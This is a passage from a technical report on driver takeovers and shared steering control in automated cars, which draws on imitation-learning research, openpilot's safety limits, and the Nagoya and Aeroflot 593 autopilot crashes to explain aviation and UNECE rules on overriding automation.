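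This filter would probably remove the sidewalk detour, because a parked van does nothing unexpected, and it would probably remove the accelerator press in Katy for the same reason. That would stop the policy from copying either driver but would not prepare it for being on a sidewalk or traveling at 70 mph on a residential street. The filter also removes cases where the driver avoids garbage that the sensors' software missed, since Zhou and colleagues treat that as a failure of perception. Those cases would be worth keeping for an end-to-end policy, where one network handles both perception and driving.

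Adding a context label keeps the recording and gives the reason for the takeover. Gao and colleagues worked with a model that generates a short instruction for itself before it plans a path. When an imminent collision triggered a takeover, they changed the instruction in the training data from slowing down behind the vehicle ahead to stopping at once to avoid a collision. They also gave the model such instructions for the second before the takeover, when there was no expert driving to copy. The model's score on a simulated driving benchmark rose by 4.93 points to 89.72.

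For the detour, the label might be "lane blocked, sidewalk empty, driver chose to go around". The policy could then learn to associate driving on the sidewalk with that description instead of with every stopped van, and the carmaker could forbid the maneuver whenever the model produces the description.

The reason for a takeover is easier to label accurately in simulation. Gao and colleagues used a program that took over according to fixed rules, so the reason was always known. *TakeAD* (2025), which combines DAgger with training on preferences between driving options, also uses a software expert. Real drivers have to report their reasons. Electrek reports that after a takeover, Tesla's prompt stays on the screen until the driver chooses Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note. None of the four options fits a sidewalk detour well. According to ArenaEV, an electric-car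 news site, drivers often choose at random because the options don't match what happened. A voice note could be much more informative.

Developers can also turn a takeover into a reward or penalty. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the human's action a value of +1 and the policy's overridden action a value of −1. For the sidewalk detour, this would be worse than copying the driver's action, because the policy would learn both that driving on the sidewalk is good and that waiting behind the van is bad.

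Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, penalize only the step just before the human intervenes and don't require the policy to copy what the human does next. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the hard braking would teach the policy the wrong thing, because it should learn to avoid that situation. In simulated robot tasks, their method did two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, and its advantage grew when the human's actions were poorer.

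With this reward, the policy might learn to change lanes before it reaches the van, or to stop farther back to leave room to steer out. But the reward doesn't penalize driving on the sidewalk itself. The carmaker would need to add a penalty for that, with an exception for a car returning to the road.

### A robot that belongs on the sidewalk

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to follow sidewalks using a camera. A person walked nearby with a remote control and disengaged the robot when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then put it back on the sidewalk and switched it on again. The data covered 17.4 km and included 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 m.

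Kahn and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely a disengagement was, given the camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk. On 2.3 km of new sidewalks, it averaged 87.5 m between disengagements, compared with 13.4 m for a robot trained by behavior cloning on the same data. In another test, further training on the robot's first run along a route raised the average from 101.2 m to 218.3 m, though the second figure was measured on that same route.

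Part of this gap probably comes from how Kahn and colleagues filtered the data for behavior cloning. They left out all data within 2 m of a disengagement so that the robot would not copy its own mistakes. This also removed the views just before a failure, which LaND could use as warnings.

For this robot, the sidewalk is familiar and the middle of the street is out of distribution, the reverse of the situation for a car. Whether a sidewalk is out of distribution depends on the training data, so a carmaker could make it familiar to a car by adding enough recordings. But more data wouldn't change the fact that the robot is allowed on the sidewalk and the car generally isn't. The added recordings could even make a check based on uncertainty misleading, because several networks trained on the same detours might all predict driving along the sidewalk, and the measured uncertainty would be low.

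LaND also doesn't teach the robot to return from the street. In training, Kahn and colleagues assume that once a person disengages the robot, it stays disengaged whatever it does next. A human always repositioned it. The car that learned by self-play has a similar gap, because its training stopped at the road edge.

### The takeovers that nobody made

Takeover data has a selection bias because it records where people intervened, which is not always where they should have. DAgger largely avoids this by having the expert label every state the policy visits. HG-DAgger gives the driver full control of the car, but it collects corrections only where the driver noticed a problem.

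Suppose a fleet passes cyclists too closely 1,000 times and misses 1,000 highway exits. Drivers take over in 50 of the close passes and 600 of the missed exits. The logs contain 12 times as many corrections for missed exits as for close passes, although the two mistakes were equally common and the close passes were far more dangerous.

The other 950 close passes can do further harm because Ren and colleagues treat automated driving with no takeover as a good example, so their scorer would learn to favor paths like these. In their data, navigation and lane changes account for 69% of takeovers, while braking, traffic signals and all other problems except obstacle avoidance make up about 8%. This may partly be because drivers notice a wrong turn more easily than slightly late braking.

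Drivers also intervene when the software is right, for example by pressing the accelerator to hurry the car through a stop sign. If Tesla penalized whatever the software did just before each press, the policy would learn not to stop fully at stop signs.

Luo and colleagues assume only that people intervene more often when the policy is doing worse, so not every intervention has to be justified. This assumption may be true of driving overall but false at stop signs, where the software's legal behavior annoys people. In Li and colleagues' theory, the upper limit on the chance of failure rises with both the probability that the human acts unsafely and the probability that the human fails to step in.

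To reduce the influence of unnecessary takeovers on training, a developer could use the simulation method that Waymo applied in Phoenix to identify the few takeovers that probably prevented a collision, and give those more weight. But this method only examines takeovers, so it can't find the moments when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

Ren and colleagues tested a version of their method that could help with mistakes drivers miss. It replaced a target wherever any candidate scored higher during automated driving, even if no takeover followed. It passed 79.4% of test scenes, 12 fewer scenes than the standard version, which passed 81.4%. But every test scene came from a takeover log, so the test could not measure whether this version fixed mistakes that drivers had missed.

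A carmaker could find those mistakes by having trained reviewers watch randomly chosen minutes of driving, with and without takeovers, and mark where they would have intervened. A few thousand minutes would be enough to estimate how often drivers miss each common type of mistake, and the carmaker could weight the takeover data accordingly. Estimating this for rare mistakes would require a much larger sample, or a search for specific situations such as passing a cyclist.

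## Steering shared between driver and automation

A takeover switches the software off, but under shared control the driver can correct its steering while it stays on.

### Averaging two commands

The simplest way to combine two steering commands is a weighted average:

u = a × h + (1 − a) × s

Here h is the driver's command, s is the software's, and u is the command that reaches the wheels. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the driver's share of the authority. In an ordinary override, a jumps from 0 to 1. If the driver steers 4° left, the software steers 2° left and a is 0.5, the car steers 3° left, which is probably an acceptable substitute for either command.

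Suppose a mattress is lying in the road. The driver steers 10° left, and the software steers 10° right. Either command alone would avoid the mattress. With equal weights, and counting right as positive, the combined command is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the car drives straight into the mattress.

Giving the driver somewhat more authority doesn't solve this. For these two commands, u = 10 − 20a. If the car must steer at least 5° in either direction to miss the mattress, it will hit the mattress for every a between 0.25 and 0.75. Better software wouldn't help either, because neither command was wrong. Averaging is safe only when every command between the two is also safe, which isn't the case when there is an obstacle in the middle.

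A car could calculate the path that the blended command would produce and, if the car would hit something on that path, follow only the driver's command or only the automation's. But it would then be switching control again instead of sharing it.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, object more broadly that blending depends on accurate predictions of what the person intends and on hand-tuned shares of control, often has no guarantee of stability, and needs the person's input at every moment. They instead calculate when control should switch between the person and the software. In their model, a person should override the software if the expected benefit is at least the penalty for intervening divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If the penalty is 2 units and half of attempts succeed, the expected benefit must be at least 4 units.

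### Feeling the software through the wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver's and the software's commands combine at the steering wheel. A motor applies torque toward the software's path, the driver feels that torque, and the wheel responds to the sum of the motor's and the driver's torques. There is no fixed a, because drivers increase their share by pushing harder.

If the driver applies 2 newton-meters to the left to avoid a mattress in the road and the motor applies 2 to the right, the wheel initially stays where it is. The driver can feel the motor resisting and push harder, which works if the motor's torque limit is low enough. But at 30 mph, the car would travel about 7 m in half a second of this struggle.

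George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared this design with takeover at a torque threshold. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They drove a 1.4 km stretch of two-lane rural road in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorized steering wheel. Cruise control held the car at 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. They had to overtake nine vehicles going 40 km/h while five others came toward them.

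Each person drove once manually and four times in each automated mode. In all 192 automated drives, the software's path at some point led into a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver's steering could prevent a crash.

In the takeover mode, the driver gained full control by applying more than 0.2 newton-meters of torque. The software gradually resumed steering once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. By the earlier estimate, a resting arm produces 13 times that threshold, so almost any touch counted as a takeover. George and colleagues stress that neither mode represents the best current design.

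They report the differences in standard deviations, which compare the gap between the modes with the usual spread of the results.

| Measure | Haptic shared control, compared with takeover |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the software's failure | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 |
| Driver's strongest steering torque | Lower by 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
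| Time spent in the oncoming lane | Shorter by 0.46 |
| Distance from the software's path | No clear difference |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No clear difference |

The takeover counts are hard to compare between the two modes. In takeover mode, George and colleagues counted each time the driver's torque crossed the threshold. In haptic mode, they counted each time the driver and the software started pulling in opposite directions. Three quick corrections could therefore count as three takeovers in haptic mode but only one in takeover mode, because there the software stayed off for at least a second after each touch. They also detected the driver's reaction with different signals in the two modes, so part of the difference between the modes may come from the measurement.

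The time to collision is better evidence because it was defined the same way in both modes. It suggests that haptic control left drivers a slightly larger margin. The result for the oncoming lane came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons, so another study needs to confirm it.

After each drive, participants rated how responsible they had felt. The ratings were high in both the takeover and haptic modes and did not differ significantly between them. Neither the number of takeovers nor the distance from the software's path predicted the ratings. One participant wrote that they felt less responsible in takeover mode when they were not physically steering, and another wrote that they felt less responsible in haptic mode when the wheel forced certain moves.

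The ratings may have been high because the researchers had told everyone to intervene if the software behaved unsafely. George and colleagues note that people accepted this responsibility even though the system's limitations may have made it harder to fulfill. A driver's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence of how much control the driver had.

The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. The software followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and did not adapt to them. Careful tuning alone can apparently create a feeling of cooperation, which makes a car more pleasant to drive but could also lead drivers to trust it too much.

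### Sharing control during a takeover

Shared control can also make a takeover gradual. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) simulated transfers of steering from software to driver at 120 km/h, using driver models based on recordings of ten people. In a double lane change, sharing control equally during the transfer reduced a combined measure of path error, sideslip and steering effort by about 11% compared with a sudden switch. Adjusting the shares to the driver's performance reduced it by a further 14%.

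In the adaptive version, the driver's share of steering authority during the transfer is 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × offset + k₂ × heading error, 1), with both errors measured from a reference path. The driver has at most half of the authority, and less as either error grows. If k₁ were 0.25 per meter, a driver 2 m off the path would have none.

That is sensible in the simulation, where the driver and the software have the same target path. On a real road, the driver might be swerving around something the software hasn't detected, like the ladder in the earlier example, and the formula would shift authority from the driver to the software when the driver needed it most.

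### A controller that intervenes as little as possible

Drivers and automation can share control of speed as well as steering. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, designed a controller that helps a driver merge between two cars by adjusting acceleration and braking. Their model leaves out steering. The controller adds its command s to the driver's command h instead of averaging the two, so the car's acceleration is u = h + s.

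The guarantee concerns how speed changes spread through traffic, such as when the car in front of the gap brakes and speeds up again. Each car's disturbance is the squared difference between its speed and the steady speed, added up over time. Wu and colleagues prove that with their basic controller, the disturbance of the car behind the gap is on average at most γ² times that of the car in front, where γ is no greater than 1. The merging car therefore doesn't amplify the disturbance. This makes traffic smoother, but it doesn't prove that the cars won't collide.

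The minimal-intervention version limits the software's involvement by adding a penalty, β² times the total squared assistance, to the quantity that must stay small, so a larger β means less help. The penalty also weakens the guarantee, because the proof for this version requires only some finite γ, which may be greater than 1. The limit that Wu and colleagues could prove was more than twice as large at β = 5 as at β = 1.

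The proofs also depend on a specific model of the driver:

- The driver is always in one of two modes, for low or high task difficulty, and switches between them at random with fixed average rates. With the rates they estimated from real traffic, the low-difficulty mode lasts 22 seconds on average and the high-difficulty mode 9 seconds.
- In each mode, the driver's acceleration is a known function of the speeds and gaps, and close to linear for small changes around a steady speed.
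- The software may misjudge the mode, but the error rates are known. In the main simulations, it misjudged 5% of switches.

The modeled driver responds to traffic but not to the assistance, so the model leaves out escalating conflict between driver and software. For example, a real driver who feels the car slowing when they want to speed up may press the accelerator harder, and the software might then brake more.

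The results below come from simulated braking by the car in front and from a replay of recorded traffic on Interstate 80 in California. A ratio above 1 means the car behind had a larger speed disturbance than the car in front.

| Test | Control | Lane change possible after | Disturbance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated braking | Driver alone | 7.5 s | 1.59 |
| Simulated braking | Basic controller | 4.6 s | 0.86 |
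| Simulated braking | Minimal intervention, β = 1 | 5.6 s | 0.80 |
| Recorded traffic | Driver alone | 6.2 s | 2.28 |
| Recorded traffic | Minimal intervention | 5.1 s | 2.02 |

In the recorded traffic, the controller helped but did not bring the ratio below 1. Wu and colleagues note that they could measure the ratio only over a limited time, while the mathematical guarantee covers unlimited time. Real traffic also does not start from the steady state that the proof assumes. Whatever the reason, a driver on that road would not have had the damping that the basic controller provides in theory.

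### Torque limits in openpilot

Openpilot, which is used in cars on public roads, lets the driver and the software share the steering. Its code for Subaru cars limits the software's steering torque according to the driver's torque before sending the command to the car. A driver can hold the car toward one side of the lane to leave more room for a truck, and the software steers normally again when the driver lets go. A patent text on uspto.report describes a similar approach that lowers the limit on automatic steering as the driver's torque rises but keeps the feature active.

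Suppose, as a made-up example, that the software can apply up to 3 newton-meters of torque. If the driver pushes against it with a torque d greater than 1 newton-meter, the limit falls to 3 − 2 × (d − 1), but never below zero. The last column ignores power assistance and assumes the software pushes as hard as the limit allows.

| Driver's torque | Software's limit | Net torque in the driver's direction |
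|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The wheel begins to turn in the driver's direction when the driver applies about 1.7 newton-meters of torque, and the software's resistance fades as the driver applies more. This avoids the sudden release that a simple threshold causes.

This arrangement doesn't prevent accidental overrides. An arm resting on the wheel and applying 2.6 newton-meters would reduce the software's opposing torque to zero until the arm moved. Until then, the display might still show the software as active while the car drifted toward the next lane.

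Openpilot also has limits that don't depend on the driver's torque. Its developer, comma.ai, explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that a separate device called the panda sits between openpilot and the car. The panda checks commands before they reach the car's network and blocks openpilot's control messages when the driver brakes or cancels cruise control. These safeguards don't depend on the neural network, so comma.ai tells people who modify openpilot that they can change the driving model as long as they don't change the panda's code or the driver monitoring.

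According to the same post, pressing the accelerator also cancelled openpilot by default, but a setting let the driver press it while the system stayed on, as in Super Cruise and Autopilot. The newer documentation page *Safety* lists only the brake and the cancel button as ways the driver must always be able to retake control.

That page also lists a steering limit under which the software needs at least 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways. A fault at full strength could therefore carry a centered car the 0.9 m to the lane line in slightly less than 0.9 seconds, while the test drivers in the review by Liang and colleagues needed 1.14 seconds on average to take over. A driver holding the wheel would feel the turn begin and might react sooner, but one with no hands on the wheel would probably react too late to stay in the lane.

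A tighter torque limit would give the driver more time but leave the software less able to follow sharp curves. A torque limit also does not ensure that the software steers in the right direction. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that openpilot may steer unexpectedly and may not steer around stopped vehicles, construction barriers or pedestrians.

### Do the guarantees hold for a learned policy?

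A limit like the panda's holds for any neural network, even one in an out-of-distribution state, because the panda checks the command after the network produces it. If the limit is 3 newton-meters, the car will not receive a command for 5. But the same command can have very different effects at different speeds. At the same steering angle, a car doing 70 mph needs about 5.4 times as much sideways grip as one doing 30. A limit set for 30 mph may therefore not be safe after the driver speeds up with an accelerator override.

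By contrast, the proofs by Wu and colleagues depend on what the software will do in each state. Their controller multiplies each speed and gap error by a known number, which lets them calculate how a disturbance will develop, but a learned policy has no such short formula. Banik and Hovakimyan's switching rule also takes the control policies of both the human and the software as given.

One way to extend a proof to a learned policy is to treat the network as a known controller plus an error. Suppose the known controller corrects a sideways offset y at a rate of k × y, while the error moves the car sideways at up to w meters per second. Then dy/dt = −k × y + error, and the offset eventually stays within w / k, which is 0.2 m if k is 0.5 per second and w is 0.1 m/s.

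The mathematics remains correct in an out-of-distribution state, but the value of w may be unknown there. If the network's error on a grass verge is 1 m/s instead of 0.1, the bound is 2 m, which is too large to be useful for staying in a lane. The vehicle model can also fail. Shehmar and colleagues describe theirs, which assumes a constant speed, as a good approximation up to a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², about half of what tires can provide on dry pavement.

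Sharing control can itself create a state unfamiliar to the policy. If the driver pulls left while the policy commands a right turn, the policy's next camera images show the car going left. This mismatch, like the one in an accelerator override, is rare in training data, so the policy may respond badly, for instance by steering harder and harder to the right. One participant in the study by George and colleagues reported erratic movements when driver and software disagreed, even though that software was only following a fixed path. A torque limit would let the driver overpower a bad response from the policy, but would not make the response correct.

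Developers could reduce the problem by training a policy with simulated drivers who push against it. They could also make the policy's share of the steering depend on an estimate of whether it can drive safely from the current state, like the one that Guan and Li trained. The policy would then have its full steering torque on a familiar road and very little on a grass verge. The driver would feel the wheel go light as a warning, but would also have to do most of the steering where steering is hardest.

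## The Nagoya air crash and aviation's rule on overriding an autopilot

Aircraft makers had to deal with people working against automation that was still engaged long before carmakers did. On the evening of April 26, 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 from Taipei, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died and the other seven were seriously injured. For half a minute during the approach, the first officer had pushed on the controls to lower the nose while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it.

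This autopilot followed control laws that engineers had written, so it was not a learned policy operating outside its training. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's official account of the crash, describes how investigators fed the recorded flight data into a computer simulation. The simulated tail moved much as the real one had, which showed that the system had worked as designed.

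### What trim does

An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts. The elevators, hinged flaps along the rear edge, move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The stabilizer, the large surface in front of them, can tilt as a whole. The pilot or autopilot trims the airplane by tilting the stabilizer until the airplane balances with no force on the column. Without trimming, a pilot might have to hold the column forward for an hour to fly level.

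On the A300-600R, the whole tail surface has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabilizer one degree affects pitch much more than moving the elevators one degree.

If a pilot pushed hard enough on the column with the autopilot on, a clutch disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevators and the pilot moved them instead. The autopilot stayed on, however, and kept trimming the stabilizer toward its own target. The override was only partial, because the pilot and the autopilot each controlled a surface that pitched the nose up or down.

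### One hundred seconds

The first officer was flying by hand at about 1,070 feet when he tripped the go-around lever by mistake. This engaged go-around mode, which adds thrust and commands a climb to abandon a landing. The lever sits just below the thrust levers' knobs, and pilots pull it in the same direction as the thrust levers when reducing thrust.

The captain noticed and told him to "disengage it". Pressing the landing-mode button could not disengage it, because the crew first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance. They probably pressed only that button.

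One of the pilots then engaged both autopilots, perhaps to help return to the normal descent path. Neither pilot announced it on the recording, and investigators could not determine who did it. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the captain told the first officer to push harder.

| Local time (p.m.) | Event | Elevators, nose-down | Stabilizer, nose-up | Nose above horizon |
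|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:14:05 | First officer trips the go-around lever | 0.3° | 5.3° | 4.0° |
| 8:14:18 | Crew engages both autopilots | 3.5° | 5.3° | 5.3° |
| 8:14:37 | Stabilizer nears its limit | 8.5° | 12.3° | 3.5° |
| 8:14:49 | First officer switches the autopilots off | 9.9° | 12.3° | 5.5° |
| 8:14:57 | Automatic stall protection adds thrust | 9.9° | 12.3° | 8.6° |
| 8:15:03 | Captain takes over and pushes fully forward | 14.1° | 12.3° | 10.6° |
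| 8:15:11 | Captain applies full thrust to go around | 14.1° | 12.3° | 21.5° |
| 8:15:25 | Stall warning sounds | 11.7° | 8.1° | 52.2° |

At first the elevators and the stabilizer roughly cancelled each other out. The airplane began to descend and the approach seemed to be recovering, but the first officer was using up more and more of the elevators' travel. Suppose, for illustration, that each degree of stabilizer offsets two degrees of elevator. Cancelling the extra 7° of nose-up trim would then take 14° of elevator, almost exactly what the captain had with the column fully forward. He would have had nothing left to counter the engines, which also raise the nose when thrust increases.

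The first officer pressed the trim switch three times, but it had no effect while the autopilots were on. When he switched them off, the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had moved it. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

The captain at first reduced thrust to continue the landing, then changed his mind and applied full power. With the autopilots off, the trim switch worked again, but he used it only in short bursts, apparently because he did not know how far the stabilizer had moved. The airplane climbed steeply, slowed below 75 knots and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ground at 8:15:45.

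### Why trained pilots kept pushing

The display showed go-around mode and the captain pointed it out twice, so this was not the usual kind of mode confusion. The crew missed the position of the tail, which was shown only by two indicators and a pair of turning wheels on the center pedestal, in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally included a sound for trim movement. British regulators wanted less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it completely whenever the autopilot was in command.

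The effect of pushing on the column also depended on the autopilot's mode. In most modes, 15 kg of force (about 33 lb) disconnected the autopilot. While the autopilot was joining the descent path to the runway, the pilot could push gently to help it. In go-around mode and near the end of an automatic landing, no amount of force would disconnect it. The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought this might have led him to believe he could safely overpower the autopilot.

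Both pilots had completed their required training, and the first officer had flown more than 1,000 hours in this type of aircraft. A checklist from his simulator course has a mark next to an exercise on misusing the autopilot during a go-around, but investigators could not find out how he had carried out the exercise. The captain's course did not include it.

Airbus warned in its manual that overriding the autopilot would not stop it from trimming, but also described the override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally. The manual did not explain how to decide which advice applied, and a crew whose airplane keeps climbing unexpectedly could easily conclude that the autopilot is faulty. The commission's twelve contributing factors cover both the design and the crew, including the captain's delay in taking over and inadequate coordination between the two pilots.

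### A modification that waited for repairs

Crews of Airbus aircraft had already made control inputs that opposed the autopilot in three serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. On June 24, 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot applied more than 15 kg of force to the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the change "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory".

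China Airlines decided to modify its flight control computers when they next needed repair. None went in for repair during the ten months before the crash, so Flight 140 flew without the modification. The Singapore repair shop the airline used did not offer the modification until December 1993.

The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim, and the details support this. The autopilots were on only between about 1,040 and 700 feet, and according to the manual, overriding the elevators in that mode took about 20 kg of push. The first officer was probably pushing hard enough that the modified autopilot would have disconnected early, before the stabilizer had moved far.

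Taiwan's aviation authority ordered China Airlines to make the change within days of the crash. France issued an order in August giving operators 24 months, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 60 days from November 2. Airbus relabelled the modification "Mandatory" in December.

Airbus's modification still did not protect against this below 400 feet. If a pilot tried to hold the nose down during a go-around that began there, the autopilot could trim the stabilizer nose-up, just as before. Airbus may have accepted this because accidentally knocking the controls and disconnecting the autopilot just above the runway in fog is also dangerous. The NTSB recommended that the autopilot disconnect under a specified force at any altitude and in any mode, and that pilots be alerted whenever the stabilizer is moving.

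### The autopilot that let go without a warning

About five weeks before the Nagoya crash, Aeroflot Flight 593 crashed in Siberia, killing all 75 people aboard. The pilot in charge of the Airbus A310 had let his 15-year-old son sit in his seat and turn the control wheel. According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), the autopilot was turning the airplane back toward its course while the boy, the co-pilot or both held the wheels almost still.

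After nearly half a minute, the combined force reached 11 to 13 kg. A clutch then disconnected the autopilot's motor from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the airplane. The autopilot still controlled altitude, and the display kept showing the mode the pilot had selected. No light or sound signaled the change. With two people holding the wheels, the co-pilot may also have attributed any change in force to the boy.

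The airplane was banked 15° to the right at that point, and the bank grew too slowly for anyone to feel. The boy noticed first and asked why the airplane was turning. The adults guessed that they had entered a holding pattern. By the time the co-pilot tried to level the wings, about 25 seconds after the release, the bank had reached 63°.

Altitude control had meanwhile made the bank more dangerous. To hold its altitude while banked at an angle φ, an airplane needs lift equal to its weight divided by the cosine of φ. That is 1.04 times its weight at 15°, 1.41 times at 45° and 1.56 times at 50°. The autopilot kept raising the nose to get the extra lift, which brought the wings closer to a stall. Just past 50°, the recorder shows a load of 1.6 times normal and the shaking that comes before a stall. The airplane fell into a dive, climbed out of it too steeply, entered a spin and crashed.

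The two crews made opposite mistakes. The Nagoya crew acted as if pushing on the control column were enough, but the autopilot was still trimming against them. The crew over Siberia believed the autopilot was controlling the roll when it no longer was. The boy should never have been at the controls, and the Russian Ministry of Transport puts the decision to allow it first among the causes. Even so, an alarm when the autopilot stopped controlling the roll would have alerted the co-pilot while the bank was still mild.

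### What the regulation requires

The US regulation on airliner autopilots is section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An older version, the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978), already required an autopilot linked to navigation equipment to show its current mode. The Nagoya crew had that information, so a better mode display alone would not have solved their problem.

In a notice titled *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System Requirements Harmonization and Technology Update* (1997), the FAA asked an advisory committee to review the US and European rules together. The committee's advice led to a revised rule, according to *SE032*, a set of safety recommendations that also calls for autopilots to yield to significant manual force. The revision became law through the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), almost twelve years after Nagoya.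 The rule covers new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so older airplanes depend on individual orders like those that followed the crash.

The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, includes these requirements:

- Under paragraph (l), the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.
- Paragraph (m) applies the same test to automatic thrust. Pilots must also be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.
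- Paragraph (j) requires a warning that each pilot can both see and hear whenever the autopilot disengages. It must be distinct from every other cockpit warning.
- Paragraphs (d) and (e) limit how much the airplane may lurch when any automatic control disengages. In normal conditions, the disturbance must be minor. In unusual ones it may be significant, but a pilot must be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

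Paragraph (l) doesn't specify a force or require the autopilot to disconnect. A manufacturer can choose another design if it shows that the result is safe. This makes the rule flexible, but its effect depends heavily on what the manufacturer and the FAA count as a potential hazard.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, but a manufacturer may propose others.

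If the autopilot disconnects under force, the threshold should match a deliberate attempt to overpower it, so that a pilot who gently bumps the column while getting into the seat does not switch it off. The circular gives 25 lb (about 11 kg) as a suitable force on some aircraft outside the approach, and accepts higher forces for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds. On Flight 593, the autopilot released the ailerons at close to 25 lb, a reasonable threshold by later standards, but it released no other control and gave no warning.

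A force below the threshold must also be safe, however long the pilot applies it. In the circular's example, which closely resembles the Nagoya crash, automatic trim should not run against the pilot if this would cause unacceptable motion once the autopilot disconnects. If the autopilot is designed to stay on under any force, the airplane must remain safe both while the pilot is pushing and when the pilot suddenly lets go.

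The circular also recommends an alert before trouble starts, under the heading "bark before bite". An autopilot can hold a steady correction for a long time, for instance against ice on one wing, and leave the pilot with a badly unbalanced airplane when it disconnects. Manufacturers should consider alerts for a sustained roll or pitch command and for a bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's normal limits. On Flight 593, a bank alert could have sounded at 30°, its autopilot's normal limit, well before the co-pilot reacted. Manufacturers should also set the thresholds carefully, because too many alerts would be a nuisance.

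One switch should normally engage the autopilot in both pitch and roll. If a manufacturer has a reason to let pilots engage them separately, the cockpit should show the status of each. After the autopilot disengages, the audible warning should continue until a pilot silences it, for example by pressing the disconnect button.

To prove all this, manufacturers can combine analysis, laboratory tests, simulator sessions and flight tests, and should agree on the mix with the FAA early. The analysis has to cover failures, including a disconnect button that doesn't work. The FAA also recommends evaluating whether the displays and alerts keep pilots aware of what the system is doing. The circular's guidance on flight and simulator tests includes crew overrides.

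A test for the Nagoya hazard could start with the autopilot in go-around mode. The pilot would push the control column with slightly less than the disconnect force for 30 seconds while engineers recorded the stabilizer's movement. The pilot would then let go in one run and press the disconnect button in another, and the engineers would measure how far the nose moved and how much force the pilot needed to stop it. They would need to repeat this in other modes and at other altitudes, because the A300's response to the same push depended on both.

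### Where the comparison with cars holds

Flight 593 is the closest match for an accelerator override. The people at the controls set the bank while the autopilot tried to hold altitude in a turn that needed more and more lift. In Key Largo, the driver set the speed while Autopilot steered, and a higher speed makes any curve harder to follow. In both cases, the human's input makes the software's task harder, and the software can't undo that input with the control it has left.

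When a driver turned the wheel, Tesla's older Autopilot switched off the steering but left the cruise control on, a weakness similar to the A310's. The A310's crew had about 25 seconds, but a car can leave its lane in under a second, so an alert that would have been early enough in the airplane could come too late on a highway.

The trim problem can occur in a car whose steering controller adds up small errors over time. Suppose the controller adds 0.05° of steering per second for each meter the car is off center. If a driver holds the car half a meter to the right for ten seconds to stay clear of a truck, without switching the controller off, the controller builds up 0.25° of left steering. When the driver lets go at 60 mph, that steering alone could move the car about half a meter left, toward the truck, in the first second. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the sum while the driver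 is steering, the same remedy as stopping automatic trim during an override.

Freezing the accumulated correction works if it is a number in a written formula. A learned policy that uses several seconds of past driving might respond to the driver's resistance in a similar way, but engineers could not find a single number to freeze. They would have to test many combinations of speed, road and driver input, or limit the policy's commands with separate software.

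Drivers also get far less training than the crews in these crashes, who had studied the autopilot's modes and still misjudged what it would do. Road vehicles are approved under different rules, but the wording of paragraph (l) doesn't depend on how the software was made. A carmaker could adopt the same standard for a learned policy, though it would be harder to show that the car meets it.

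## How road vehicle rules govern the driver's override

Airliner makers must show that overriding the autopilot creates no hazard. Rules for cars specify in more detail what each of the driver's controls must do, but they specify less about what the software does after an override.

In Europe and many other markets, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car. For Level 2 systems, the authority applies *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of rules for "driver control assistance systems" from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Sixty-one countries and other parties apply the regulation, according to *UN R171*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. The UN (2025) has since amended the text substantially, and the EU published the amended version, known as the 01 series, in September 2025.

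### What happens when the driver intervenes

Regulation 171 defines an override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. The system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority, so partial overrides are legal.

| Driver's action | What the system must do | How control returns |
|---|---|---|
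| Brakes harder than the system | Stop controlling speed | Automatically after moderate braking, otherwise only after a separate action by the driver |
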